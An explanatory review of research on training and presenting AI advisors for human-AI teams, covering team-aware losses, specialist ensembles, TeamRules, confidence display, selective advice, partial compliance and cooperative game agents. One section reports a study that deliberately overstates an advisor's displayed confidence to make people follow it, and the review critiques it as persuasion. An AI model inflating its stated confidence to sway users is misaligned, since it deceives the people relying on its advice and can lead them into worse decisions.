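A case counts as confident if the person's confidence is above the threshold. On the other, uncertain cases, the person follows advice only as often as the model agrees with them on the confident ones. Let d be the share of confident cases on which the two disagree, e_m the model's error rate on uncertain cases and e_h the person's. The team's error rate on uncertain cases is

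(1 − d) × e_m + d × e_h = e_m + d × (e_h − e_m)

The person's mistakes on confident cases add a constant that training can't change. The first term on the right is the model's mistakes on uncertain cases, which training lowers by making the model better at correcting the person. The second is the loss from disagreement, which training lowers by making the model agree with the person on confident cases.

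The two terms are connected because when disagreement leads the person to stop listening, the team loses the model's advantage over the person on uncertain cases. In the 100-case example, the person is right on half of the hard cases, model A on 60% and model B on 80%. Ten extra points of disagreement on the easy cases lower the team's accuracy on the hard cases by one point with A and three points with B. If the model is worse than the person on uncertain cases, the bracket is negative and disagreement helps by keeping the person from following bad advice.

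Being right is one way to agree with people, but it works only as well as their own judgement allows. For two possible answers and independent mistakes, Amin and colleagues show that

d = α × L + (1 − α) × (1 − L)

where α is the person's accuracy on confident cases and L is the model's error rate on them. If α is 0.9, even a model that is never wrong disagrees with the person on 10% of these cases. Only a model that repeats the person's mistakes gets disagreement down to zero. If the person's confident answers are no better than coin tosses, making the model more accurate has no effect on disagreement. In this formula, copying a mistake does no harm because the person would have made it anyway, so agreement is purely a way to win trust.

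### Why one model may not be enough

Amin and colleagues argue that a single model can't serve both aims, agreeing with the person and correcting them. Disagreement changes little near its minimum, so a model that agrees with the person as closely as its type allows can improve its corrections slightly while losing almost no agreement. But gaining the last bit of agreement means giving up a lot of accuracy on uncertain cases. They proved that for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the accuracy lost per unit of agreement gained grows without limit near the best-agreeing model. The proof requires that the changes that improve agreement keep making corrections worse.

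The conflict between agreeing with the person and correcting them depends on model capacity, although they describe it as an inherent limitation of single models. A network that can tell confident cases from uncertain ones could copy the person on the confident cases and give the right answer on the uncertain ones. The conflict arises when one set of parameters can't do both, as in a linear model, or when the record lacks the information needed to tell the cases apart.

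Their solution is to train two specialist models. The *complementary* model learns the correct answers, weighting each case by 1 − F(C), the weight that Mahmood and colleagues derived. The *aligned* model learns the person's own answers, weighting each case by F(C), so it concentrates on the cases where the person is sure. For each case, the system shows the person advice from one of the two models.

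Ideally, the system would show the aligned model's advice when the person is confident and the complementary model's advice otherwise, but it can't directly observe the person's confidence. Amin and colleagues therefore show the advice of whichever specialist is more confident, because a specialist tends to be confident on the kind of case it was trained for. They proved that this rule brings team accuracy within a small margin ε of perfect routing if each specialist's confidence is accurate to within ε. The proof also makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the aligned model is always the more confident one where the person is confident, which means the rule never misroutes those cases. The second is that the aligned model is at most ε less accurate than the complementary model wherever the rule wrongly picks it.

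They also worked out a minimum for the benefit of two specialists over one model:

gain ≥ ½ × (2α − 1) × μ × p(1 − p) × D²

Here p is the share of confident cases, D is the distance between the two specialists' parameters and μ measures how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from its best parameters. The gain is largest when confident and uncertain cases are equally common. If 90% of the cases are of one kind, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The gain shrinks because a single model can specialise in the common kind with little increase in overall loss. The formula applies to a weighted sum of the two specialists' losses, which is simpler than the team loss above, but Amin and colleagues argue that it still indicates how the team loss behaves.

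Simulations with invented college applicants matched the formula's predictions. The ensemble's gain over the single model grew as the two groups' admission rules became more different and as the simulated people became more accurate on confident cases, and it was largest when the groups were the same size. But the ensemble used each applicant's group to pick the specialist, while the single model, as the paper describes it, received only the grades and test score. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra information rather than from having two models.

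### The ensemble on photographs

Amin and colleagues then ran a new test with the same photographs of objects and dogs as the 2024 experiment, but simulated all the participants. They generated people's answers from the mistakes in the earlier pilot, drew each threshold at random between 0.6 and 0.8, and computed the final decisions with their own formula for reliance. They again stopped training each network at about 65% accuracy. On their own, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

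| Advisor | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned specialist | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary specialist | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on the team loss | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Both specialists, perfect routing | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Both specialists, more confident one advises | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report that the ensemble raised team accuracy by up to 9% over the standard model and 6% over the model trained on the team loss. These are relative increases, equivalent to 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points.

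The aligned specialist is the only advisor that made people perform worse than they would alone. It agrees with them where they feel sure, so they trust it, and then gives them poor advice on the cases where they need help.

The ensemble's gain is hard to attribute to better teamwork. Early stopping was meant to keep the advisors near human accuracy, but the ensemble combines two networks and reached 82.6% on its own. It is 13 points more accurate than the standard model, and that alone would make it help people more. A single network would also have become more accurate with further training. The team of person and ensemble reached 75.1%, more than seven points below the ensemble alone. Only the complementary specialist and the single model trained on the team loss produced teams that beat both the person and the model working alone, and their gains over the standard model were 0.8 and 1.8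 points.

Those gains are much smaller than the seven points Mahmood and colleagues measured with real workers on the same kind of photographs. The workers' results also give some reason to doubt the reliance formula. If objects stand in for the confident cases, people should agree with the standard model on about three-quarters of them and with the complementary model on a little more than half. The formula therefore predicts that people would follow the complementary model less often on dogs.

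In this experiment, though, the complementary model's frequent errors on golf balls and parachutes don't seem to have made workers less likely to follow its advice about dogs. With the standard model, workers gained 9 of the 15 points that separated their accuracy on dogs from the model's. With the complementary model, they gained 18 of 25 points, a larger share. This is a rough estimate, because the figures for people alone come from a separate group and workers may have been good at choosing which advice to follow. Trust might also take more than 18 photographs to decline.

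### Advice that is worth the interruption

The advisor described so far makes a recommendation on every case, and reading it takes the person no time or effort. In practice, experts need time to think through advice that contradicts them. Having two radiologists read each image improves accuracy, but hospitals in the United States have not widely adopted it because it doubles the cost of diagnosis.

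*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) includes this cost in an advisor called TeamRules. The expert decides first. The advisor then either gives no advice or recommends an answer and gives the rule behind it, such as "if the applicant has fewer than ten accounts and a recent late payment, refuse". In most of the experiments, a rule has at most three conditions so that an expert can check it.

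The training data include the expert's own decisions, their confidence in them, and a record of when they accepted advice that contradicted them. From this record, the researchers train a model that estimates p, the probability that the expert will accept contradicting advice on a given case. In later work, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, wrote the loss on each case as

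loss = p × (loss if the advice is the final decision) + (1 − p) × (loss if the expert's answer is) + κ × (1 if the advice contradicts the expert)

The last term is the burden of reconciling the two answers, relative to the harm of a wrong decision. If κ is 0.1, ten contradictions count as much as one mistake.

Without this cost, and if the advisor must speak on every case, the loss becomes a weighted average with weight p. This is the same result as in Mahmood and colleagues' derivation, and Wolczynski and colleagues had reached it in 2022. The new feature is that the advisor can stay silent. With two possible answers and equal penalties for both kinds of mistake, suppose the contradicting advice has a probability q of being right. Advising then lowers the expected loss only if

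p × (2q − 1) > κ

If κ is 0.1 and the expert accepts half of the advice that contradicts them, advice is worthwhile when it is right more than 60% of the time. If they accept only a fifth, advice must be right more than 75% of the time. An expert who seldom changes their mind should therefore get advice only when it is very likely to be correct.

Rules can't be trained by gradients, because adding or removing one changes the answers abruptly. TeamRules starts with no rules, so the expert decides everything. At each step, it picks a case at random, favouring those that contribute most to the loss, and adds or removes a rule to fix it. It usually keeps the change if the total loss falls. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that raises the loss, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a poor set of rules.

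The 2022 version gave advice only if the acceptance model put p, the probability that the person accepts the advice, at 0.5 or higher. The 2024 version gives advice if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, κ. For example, if p is 0.4 and the advice is right 95% of the time, giving it reduces the expected number of mistakes by 0.36. With κ at 0.1, the 2024 version would give the advice and the 2022 version would not.

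### How TeamRules did with simulated experts

The 2022 tests used three simulated kinds of person on five datasets. Each person was highly accurate on some cases and weak on others. A "rational" person accepted advice only where they were weak, an "irrational" one only where they were strong, and a "neutral" one mostly where they were weak but sometimes where they were strong. These are the error rates on the Fico credit applications when contradictions cost nothing:

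| Simulated person | Alone | With TeamRules | With rules that use the person's past decisions | With rules trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Irrational | 22.0% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 41.2% |

The rules trained for accuracy were the best choice for a person who knew when to accept advice. For a person who accepted advice at the wrong times, they nearly doubled the error rate. TeamRules gave that person no advice, because advice could not improve decisions that were already right, so its main benefit here was avoiding harm. With neutral people, who probably resemble real experts most, it lowered the error rate by only 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points across the five datasets. Its advantage over the other methods grew as the researchers raised the penalty for contradictions, because it then gave less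 advice.

These results assume that the developer knows exactly when the person will accept advice. To relax this assumption, the researchers trained the acceptance model on progressively fewer observations, with κ set to 0.3. TeamRules still generally beat the rules based on past decisions when the acceptance model was right only 60% to 85% of the time, depending on the simulated behaviour.

The 2024 tests used a more realistic acceptance model, taken from earlier studies of people, in which acceptance depended on both the person's confidence and the advisor's. TeamRules now attaches a confidence to each recommendation, equal to the share of training cases on which the rule was right. Training therefore favours rules reliable enough to change someone's mind. Wolczynski and colleagues compared TeamRules with an accuracy-only advisor and with versions that ignored acceptance, cost or both,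 using data on heart disease, credit and staff departures.

On heart disease, the accuracy-only advisor was right 78% of the time. It made the final decisions of a simulated doctor who was right 83% of the time worse, even when there was no penalty for contradictions. TeamRules either improved the doctor's results or left them unchanged. The other versions still harmed results at some penalty levels when the advisor was more accurate than the person.

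In one case study, the simulated doctor diagnosed 90% of men correctly but only 60% of women, and was 97.5% confident about everyone. This doctor needed help diagnosing women but was unlikely to accept it. TeamRules contradicted the doctor less often than the accuracy-only advisor did, but its advice was more accurate and more confident. It corrected more diagnoses than both the accuracy-only advisor and a version that ignored whether the doctor would accept advice.

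No real expert has used TeamRules in these studies, and collecting the data from one would take time. The expert would have to work through practice cases and respond to advice from a general-purpose model, because the personalised one does not exist yet. If the expert's trust depends on the model, as Amin and colleagues assume, their responses to the general-purpose model may not predict how they respond to the personalised one. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest monitoring the advisor's performance after deployment and retraining it when results decline.

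## Should an advisor change its stated confidence, or stay silent, to suit the person?

Developers who can't retrain a predictor to suit its users can still change what those users see. They can alter the confidence displayed beside a recommendation, withhold some recommendations, or recommend something other than the best decision because people won't always follow the advice.

### Overstating the model's confidence

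In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested whether people decide better when the confidence they see is deliberately wrong. Participants answered two-choice questions by placing a pointer on a scale with one answer at each end. The farther they placed it from the middle, the surer they were. The advisor's answer then appeared on the same scale, and participants could move their pointer.

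The four tasks had 32 questions each: naming the art period of a painting, recognising an American city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments, and guessing someone's income bracket from census details. The "AI" was the average answer of an earlier group of people, so it tended to be less confident on harder questions.

In a first round with 49 to 79 people per task, participants moved the pointer after about half of the recommendations. The researchers therefore modelled this response in two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will move the pointer, using their first answer, the advisor's confidence, whether person and advisor agree, and details such as age and education. Another predicts how far the person will move it if they do.

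The displayed confidence comes from a formula with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

displayed log-odds = α × (log-odds of the model's confidence) + β

The *log-odds* of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the model's real confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 50% appears as 73%, 60% as 80%, and 80% as 92%. The formula never changes which answer the advisor recommends. The researchers kept the two networks fixed and adjusted α and β to minimise

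average of (1 − P(react)) × (loss of the first answer) + P(react) × (loss of the updated answer)

This is a team loss like Mahmood and colleagues', except that training changes only the display, and the chance that a person reacts depends on what the display shows.

Overstating an advisor's confidence can help. Suppose a person switches to the advisor's answer only if the advisor appears more than 10 points surer than they are. They feel 70% sure but are right only half the time. The advisor is 75% confident and calibrated, so the person ignores it. If the display shows 81%, the person switches and is right 75% of the time. They now believe the answer more strongly than they should, but their average log-loss still falls from 0.78 to 0.57. If the advice were right only 55% of the time, showing 81% would raise their log-loss to 0.86. The two-parameter formula can't raise only the strong advice,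 because β raises the stated confidence of every recommendation. The fitted β was large, so even the least confident recommendations were shown with fairly high confidence.

The researchers then recruited 50 new participants per task in the United States and randomly showed each of them either the real or the altered confidence. Accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks, and more on paintings and cities, where the advice was better. They repeated the test on those two tasks with 50 people per task in the United Kingdom:

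| Task | People before advice | Advisor alone | UK gain from altered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 8.5 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 1.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | Not tested |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | Not tested |

The average UK gain of 5.2 points covers only the two tasks on which the advisor was far more accurate than the people, so almost anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. An extra experiment on the paintings supports this reading. One group of about 24 people saw the marker close to the end of the scale on every question, however confident the advisor really was. After adjustment for people's first answers, this group's accuracy rose by 29.1 points after advice, compared with 28.5 points with the fitted formula and 19.0 points with the real confidence. A display with no information about the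 advisor's uncertainty worked as well as the optimised one, so the gain probably came from persuasion.

The same persuasion would do harm if the advisor were less accurate than the person. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit fell from 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time to 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover that the advisor was overconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people don't adapt over time, and they did not test experts. They acknowledge that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user, and say the methods are not currently suitable for practical use.

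### Matching the person's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez offer a way to make confidence more useful without overstating it. Their starting point is the result described earlier, that calibrated confidence can leave a rational person unable to reach the best decisions. For example, suppose a doctor has to decide which of 400 patients are ill, with 100 patients in each cell of this table:

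| Doctor's own confidence in illness | Model's confidence 40% | Model's confidence 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 are ill | 80 are ill |
| High | 70 are ill | 40 are ill |

The model is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it rates 40% likely to be ill are ill, as are 120 of the 200 it rates 60% likely. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because more patients are ill in the lower row, where that confidence is high. The best policy gets 300 patients right by diagnosing illness only in the top-right and bottom-left cells. Under this policy, a doctor with high confidence must diagnose illness when the model's confidence is 40% and rule it out when it is 60%. A doctor who never becomes less willing to diagnose illness as either confidence rises can get at most 280 right.

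*Human-alignment* rules out such reversals. It requires that, whenever the person's confidence and the model's confidence are both at least as high in case 2 as in case 1,

P(yes in case 1) − P(yes in case 2) ≤ α

Here α is the tolerated error, unrelated to the α in the display formula. The largest violation in the table is 0.4, between the top-right and bottom-right cells. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that if the condition holds with error α, a rational person can get a result that is at most a fixed multiple of α below the best possible. If a right decision scores one point and a wrong one zero, the multiple is 2.5, so an error of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points.

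Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the model separately at each level of the person's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the display would show 10% and 80% to a doctor with low confidence, and 70% and 40% to one with high confidence. A doctor who diagnoses illness whenever the display exceeds 50% would then diagnose 300 patients correctly. Each number is the true frequency of illness among patients about whom the doctor has that level of confidence, so the system can raise accuracy without misleading anyone.

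The method has practical drawbacks. The doctor has to state a confidence before seeing the model's, the developer needs enough past cases at every level of confidence, and two doctors who are not equally confident about the same patient would see the model report different confidence.

In 2023, the evidence that alignment improves decisions was indirect. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed existing answers from 471 people on the same four tasks, which involved paintings, cities, sarcasm and census records. People with advice did better than the model alone only on the cities task, where the data contained a single violation of alignment. Because the tasks also differ in other ways, the researchers urged caution about the conclusion until it had been tested within a single task.

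*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* ran that test with the card game mentioned earlier. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black, and stated their confidence that it was red. The player then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers. Each value of the AI's confidence appeared with two piles, one with a higher share of red cards than that value and one with a share lower by the same amount, so the AI was calibrated.

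The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards to deal. One group saw too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other, so for the same AI confidence, players tended to feel surer of red where red was less likely. This group had the largest maximum alignment error, 0.20. The maximum was 0.06 for a group that saw a fair sample and 0.10 for a group whose cards exaggerated the difference between the piles.

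Players whose first guess was not the pile's majority colour were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to it if they were in one of the two better-aligned groups. But the researchers created the differences in alignment by changing what the players saw, which a developer can't do.

A fourth group better shows what a developer could achieve. These players saw the same misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's confidence using data from 302 other players. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Players ended on the majority colour about two percentage points more often, whether their first guess was right or wrong, though the evidence was weak when it was wrong. The researchers expect finer recalibration or more data to have a larger effect.

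### Advising only when it is likely to help

Developers can also leave the confidence unchanged and choose when to show it. In Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people first estimated the risk that a criminal defendant, if released before trial, would commit a crime or miss the court date. A learned rule then used the defendant's record, the person's estimate and the algorithm's estimate to determine whether to show the algorithm's estimate, which the person was free to ignore.

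The researchers trained the rule on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without help in an earlier experiment. They labelled each prediction "advise" if the algorithm's prediction was closer to the truth than the person's, and "don't advise" otherwise. Unlike TeamRules, the rule doesn't estimate whether the person will accept the advice.

They also kept the rule separate from the algorithm that estimates risk, partly so that the algorithm would learn only to predict well and not to give biased estimates that would influence the person.

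They tested the rule on 1,096 online workers, who each judged 50 defendants in one of five conditions. The *linear score* is 1 minus the error, and the *quadratic score* is 1 minus the squared error. If a person estimates a 30% risk for someone who then keeps to the terms, the error is 0.3 and the scores are 0.70 and 0.91.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Correct choice to show or withhold it | Quadratic score | Linear score | Estimates adopted exactly |
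|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.578 | 30.5% |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68.3% |
| When the learned rule chose | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.622 | 73.5% |
| Only when it beat the person's | 100% | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72.3% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 on the quadratic score and 0.60 on the linear one. The last row is an upper bound that no real system can reach, because its advisor uses the defendant's actual behaviour to decide when to advise.

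People did better with the learned rule than with constant advice on both measures, though the gain on the quadratic score was only 0.011. People with the learned rule beat the algorithm on the linear score but lost to it on the quadratic one, so Noti and Chen conclude that they performed about as well as the algorithm.

The linear score is a poor basis for that conclusion because it rewards extreme answers. About a third of the defendants broke their release terms, so someone who always answered "0%" would score about 0.67, higher than any group in the table. On the quadratic score, which rewards honest probabilities, people with the learned rule still did worse than the algorithm alone.

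The rule also led people to wrongly rate fewer harmless defendants as high-risk than constant advice did (23% against 38%), but to miss more of those who broke the terms (51% against 42%). A court might not consider this trade-off an improvement.

People adopted fewer than a third of the advisor's estimates that differed from their own when they always saw its advice, and about 70% when they saw it only sometimes. The difference appeared even when the advice came at random times, so choosing good moments to give it can't explain most of the difference. Within the random group, people who happened to get less advice followed it more, which Noti and Chen call a *scarcity effect*. They suspect that people get used to constant advice and begin to discount it, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

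If the effect holds outside the experiment, silence has a benefit that TeamRules leaves out. Withholding advice on one case could make the person more willing to follow it on another. It would also avoid the contradictions on easy cases that, according to Amin and colleagues, make users lose trust in a model.

### When people follow advice only sometimes

Suppose a doctor follows half of a system's recommendations, whatever they are, and otherwise makes their own choice as they would have without the system. If the decisions don't affect one another, the system should still recommend the best decision every time. The average result is halfway between the result of the recommendation and the result of the doctor's own choice, so a better recommendation always improves it.

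*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) showed that this reasoning fails when one decision affects the next. In a simplified version of its example, a patient on the usual drug recovers 80% of the time. A new drug raises this to 90% if the doctor later adjusts the dose, but lowers it to 40% if they don't. By habit, the doctor prescribes the usual drug and never adjusts the dose. A system that assumes full compliance recommends the new drug and then the adjustment.

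Let θ be the probability that the doctor follows each recommendation. The patient gets the new drug with probability θ, and then the adjustment with probability θ again, so the chance of recovery is

θ × [θ × 90% + (1 − θ) × 40%] + (1 − θ) × 80%

| Chance of following each recommendation | Recovery if the system recommends the new drug | Recovery if it recommends the usual drug |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% |
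| 90% | 84.5% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 80% |

Below 80%, the system should recommend the usual drug. The new drug is the better treatment, but the doctor's old habit is dangerous for patients who have taken it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that ignoring partial compliance can leave a team worse off than having no system, by an arbitrarily large margin.

The remedy takes little extra computing. The developer models what people will do as a mixture of the recommendation, with weight θ, and usual practice, with weight 1 − θ, then uses standard methods for planning sequences of decisions to find the best recommendations under that mixture. The resulting advice never does worse than usual practice, and it improves as people follow it more. The advice that is best under full compliance stays best when θ is close to 1, and the best advice changes in steps as θ falls.

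The same recommendations are also optimal in the worst case, where people deviate from them at the least helpful moments, as long as the chance of following them never falls below θ.

How much this matters depends on what people do when they don't follow the advice. In a simulated factory where workers never repaired a machine unless the system told them to, ordinary advice lost nothing when they followed at least 88% of it, but up to 13% of the achievable return when they followed less. When workers repaired the machine on their own once it broke down, ordinary advice lost at most 0.5% if they followed at least 35% of it, and at most about 4% if they followed less.

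These simulations involved no people, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field study of Alibaba's warehouses by Sun and colleagues (2022) that used a similar idea. The warehouse system recommends a box size for each order, and workers sometimes pick a different one. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations for orders where workers were more likely than not to overrule the system. Workers then deviated from the recommendations 19.3% less, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

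### Recommendations built around the person's response

A fixed θ does not allow for people following good advice more often than bad. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) lets compliance differ from case to case. In the paper's main example, an algorithm recommends hiring an applicant, recommends against it, or makes no recommendation, and a manager decides.

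McLaughlin and Spiess describe a manager by the decision the manager would make under each of these messages. Some managers ignore the algorithm, and others comply with whatever it recommends. A stranger kind does the opposite of the recommendation, and another reverses the decision they would have made alone whenever they see any recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess rule out these last two kinds by assuming that a recommendation can only move a manager towards the recommended choice. The final decision is then the recommendation if there is one and the manager complies, and the manager's own choice otherwise.

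A recommendation to hire therefore matters only for applicants whom the manager would have rejected but is willing to change their mind about. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the algorithm, and 60 of them would do well. Each good hire gains the company one point and each bad hire loses one. If the algorithm decided alone, it would hire everyone and earn 20 points. The manager, who interviews the applicants, would hire 50 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones and earn 40 points.

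If the manager follows every recommendation, a recommendation to hire would cut the result from 40 points to 20, so the algorithm should make no recommendation. If the manager follows it only when unsure, and as a result hires eight more good applicants and four more bad ones, the recommendation raises the result to 44. The algorithm's prediction is the same in both cases, but whether it should recommend hiring depends on how the manager responds.

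McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online experiment with a hypothetical hiring task. Each participant made 25 decisions with one randomly assigned recommendation algorithm. The researchers had designed the algorithms under different assumptions about compliance. Participants did better with recommendations designed to complement their judgement than with ones optimised as direct hiring decisions. The best algorithm assumed that people comply only when they are uncertain. People who used it outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone.

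Designing such an advisor is hard because people's response to a recommendation depends on what the system recommends in other cases. A recommendation to hire means less from an algorithm that recommends hiring everyone. Data on how managers respond to one algorithm may therefore not predict how they would respond to its replacement. The same problem affects TeamRules and the altered confidence display.

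If a company has only records of decisions people made without advice, it can assume that people are more willing to follow advice in the cases they handle badly, and train the algorithm on their mistakes. Or it can randomise some recommendations and observe the results.

### Advice that also teaches

All these methods evaluate advice by the decision it accompanies, but advice also affects how people decide later on their own. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who always saw the algorithm's estimates began to imitate them. The algorithm never predicted a risk of 0%. People without advice predicted 0% in 10.5% of cases and were more accurate than usual on those predictions, but people who always saw advice almost stopped making them. People advised under the learned rule still predicted 0% in 11% of cases and kept their advantage on those predictions.

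People also learned more from selective advice. Under the learned rule, their first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's 62% of the time, compared with 58% under constant advice and 52% with none. Their estimates improved relative to the algorithm's as the experiment went on, and the rule gave less advice in response. However, they improved only weakly at predicting what the defendants actually did.

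*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used offline reinforcement learning, which trains on records of past interactions instead of experimenting on people, to learn policies that adapt the support a person gets. The study rewarded some policies for accurate decisions and others for how much the person learned about the subject. The policies trained for accuracy consistently improved people's decisions, while those trained for learning helped only in specific instances.

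## Does training with a human partner in mind beat training for the strongest play?

When a model gives advice, the person accepts or rejects one recommendation per case. In a shared task, both act many times, and each action changes what the other can do next. The pair earns one score, so ordinary training already rewards the team's result, but developers still have to choose which partner the model trains with.

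### Self-play and private conventions

The usual way to train for the strongest play is *self-play*, in which an agent (a program that acts in a game or other environment) learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this success may not carry over to cooperation. In a contest, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent does at least as well against one that makes mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the agent picks an option that guarantees 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the agent picks an option that earns 8 points if its partner makes the matching move, but the partner makes a different move and they get 1.

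If a person makes the matching move half the time, the plan earns 4.5 points on average, less than a safer plan that always earns 5. Self-play doesn't reveal this because a copy of the agent always makes the matching move.

Agents that train together can also settle on signals that nobody else understands. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can't see their own cards and rely on a few permitted hints from their partners. Some agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which a human partner would not guess.

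### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points. They built five kitchens that make coordination hard, for example by making the cooks pass each other in a narrow ring.

For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between two people, split the recordings into two halves, and trained a network on each half to copy people's moves. They trained a new agent to play with the first network and used the second in place of people during tests. Self-play agents scored very well with their own copies but much worse with the second network, while the agent trained with the first network did far better with the second.

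The researchers then paired 60 online workers with one of three agents: the self-play agent, an agent trained within a group of other agents, or the agent trained with the human model. Teams that included the agent trained with the human model had the highest scores in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations.

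One likely reason is that real people adapt. In a cramped kitchen, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was in the way. People learned to step aside, which raised the team's score. The quality of the human model also mattered. The agent trained with it did less well in the two kitchens where the model copied people badly. Carroll and colleagues also tried an agent that planned its moves around the human model, but it got stuck in loops when its partner behaved differently from the model.

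The copied players behaved more erratically than self-play agents, so training with them may have helped because it exposed the new agent to more situations, not because they resembled people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Varied partners instead of human data

Later work showed that varied training partners alone can help a lot. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*. They trained 32 self-play agents independently, so that the agents developed different habits. They saved each agent at the start of training, when it had reached half of its final score, and at the end. They then trained a new agent to play with all of these saved versions. The saved versions never changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

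The agent did much worse when the researchers removed unskilled partners from its training and kept only fully trained ones. The team's deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 soups per game when the agent's partner was a model of human play, and from 8.6 to 1.0 when its partner had no training.

They also had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a changing set of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with the self-play, group-trained or human-model agents, and people preferred it to all three. Human players stood still much of the time, which a self-play agent rarely encounters in training. They also used both cooking pots about equally, as the Fictitious Co-Play agent did, while the other agents used one pot more than the other.

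The comparison may understate what human data can do. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data for the training partner, while the 2019 study had about 16 games to split. Still, the models of human play trained on this data did better than the 2019 models in three of the five kitchens and worse in the other two. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large set of partners, and that an agent trained without human data may be a poor partner if the game's score doesn't match how people approach the task.

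Simulated partners are also an incomplete test. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded human games in Overcooked with games played by learned human models, and found that the models did not cover the full range of human behaviour. Newer methods try to cover more of it. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model that generates many kinds of partner, and can combine simulated agents with small amounts of human data. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds adversarial training, which searches for partners that the agent handles badly, and tests the resulting agent with 40 people in two of the hardest kitchens.

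### Chess engines for weaker partners

In Overcooked, the agents and people have similar abilities. Chess engines are far stronger than most players, and their best moves often lead to positions that a weaker player can't handle. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built engines to play alongside weaker partners. They used two team formats:

- In *tag team*, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. They can't consult each other.
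- In *hand and brain*, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move.

The weak partners were copies of a chess model, Maia, rather than people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia to match human moves at a chosen skill level. Most tests used the weakest version, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In every match, one team had a new engine and a Maia, and the other had a Maia and Leela, a superhuman engine trained by self-play.

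Hamade and colleagues built three engines. The *tree* engine searches ahead using only Maia's predictions of moves and of who is winning. The *expector* considers who might play the next two moves and picks the option with the highest average chance of winning. For example, if an attack gives the team an 80% chance when the strong partner moves next but 40% when the weak one does, it averages 60%, so the expector prefers a quiet move that gives 65% either way. The *attuned* engine is Leela with further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams.

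The table shows each engine's share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column shows how the tag-team versions of the engines scored in ordinary chess, without partners. Where the paper gives two figures, the table shows both.

| Strong partner | Tag team against Leela's team | Hand and brain against Leela's team | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
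| Expector | 66.5% | 55% or 56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55% or 56% | 12.5% |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

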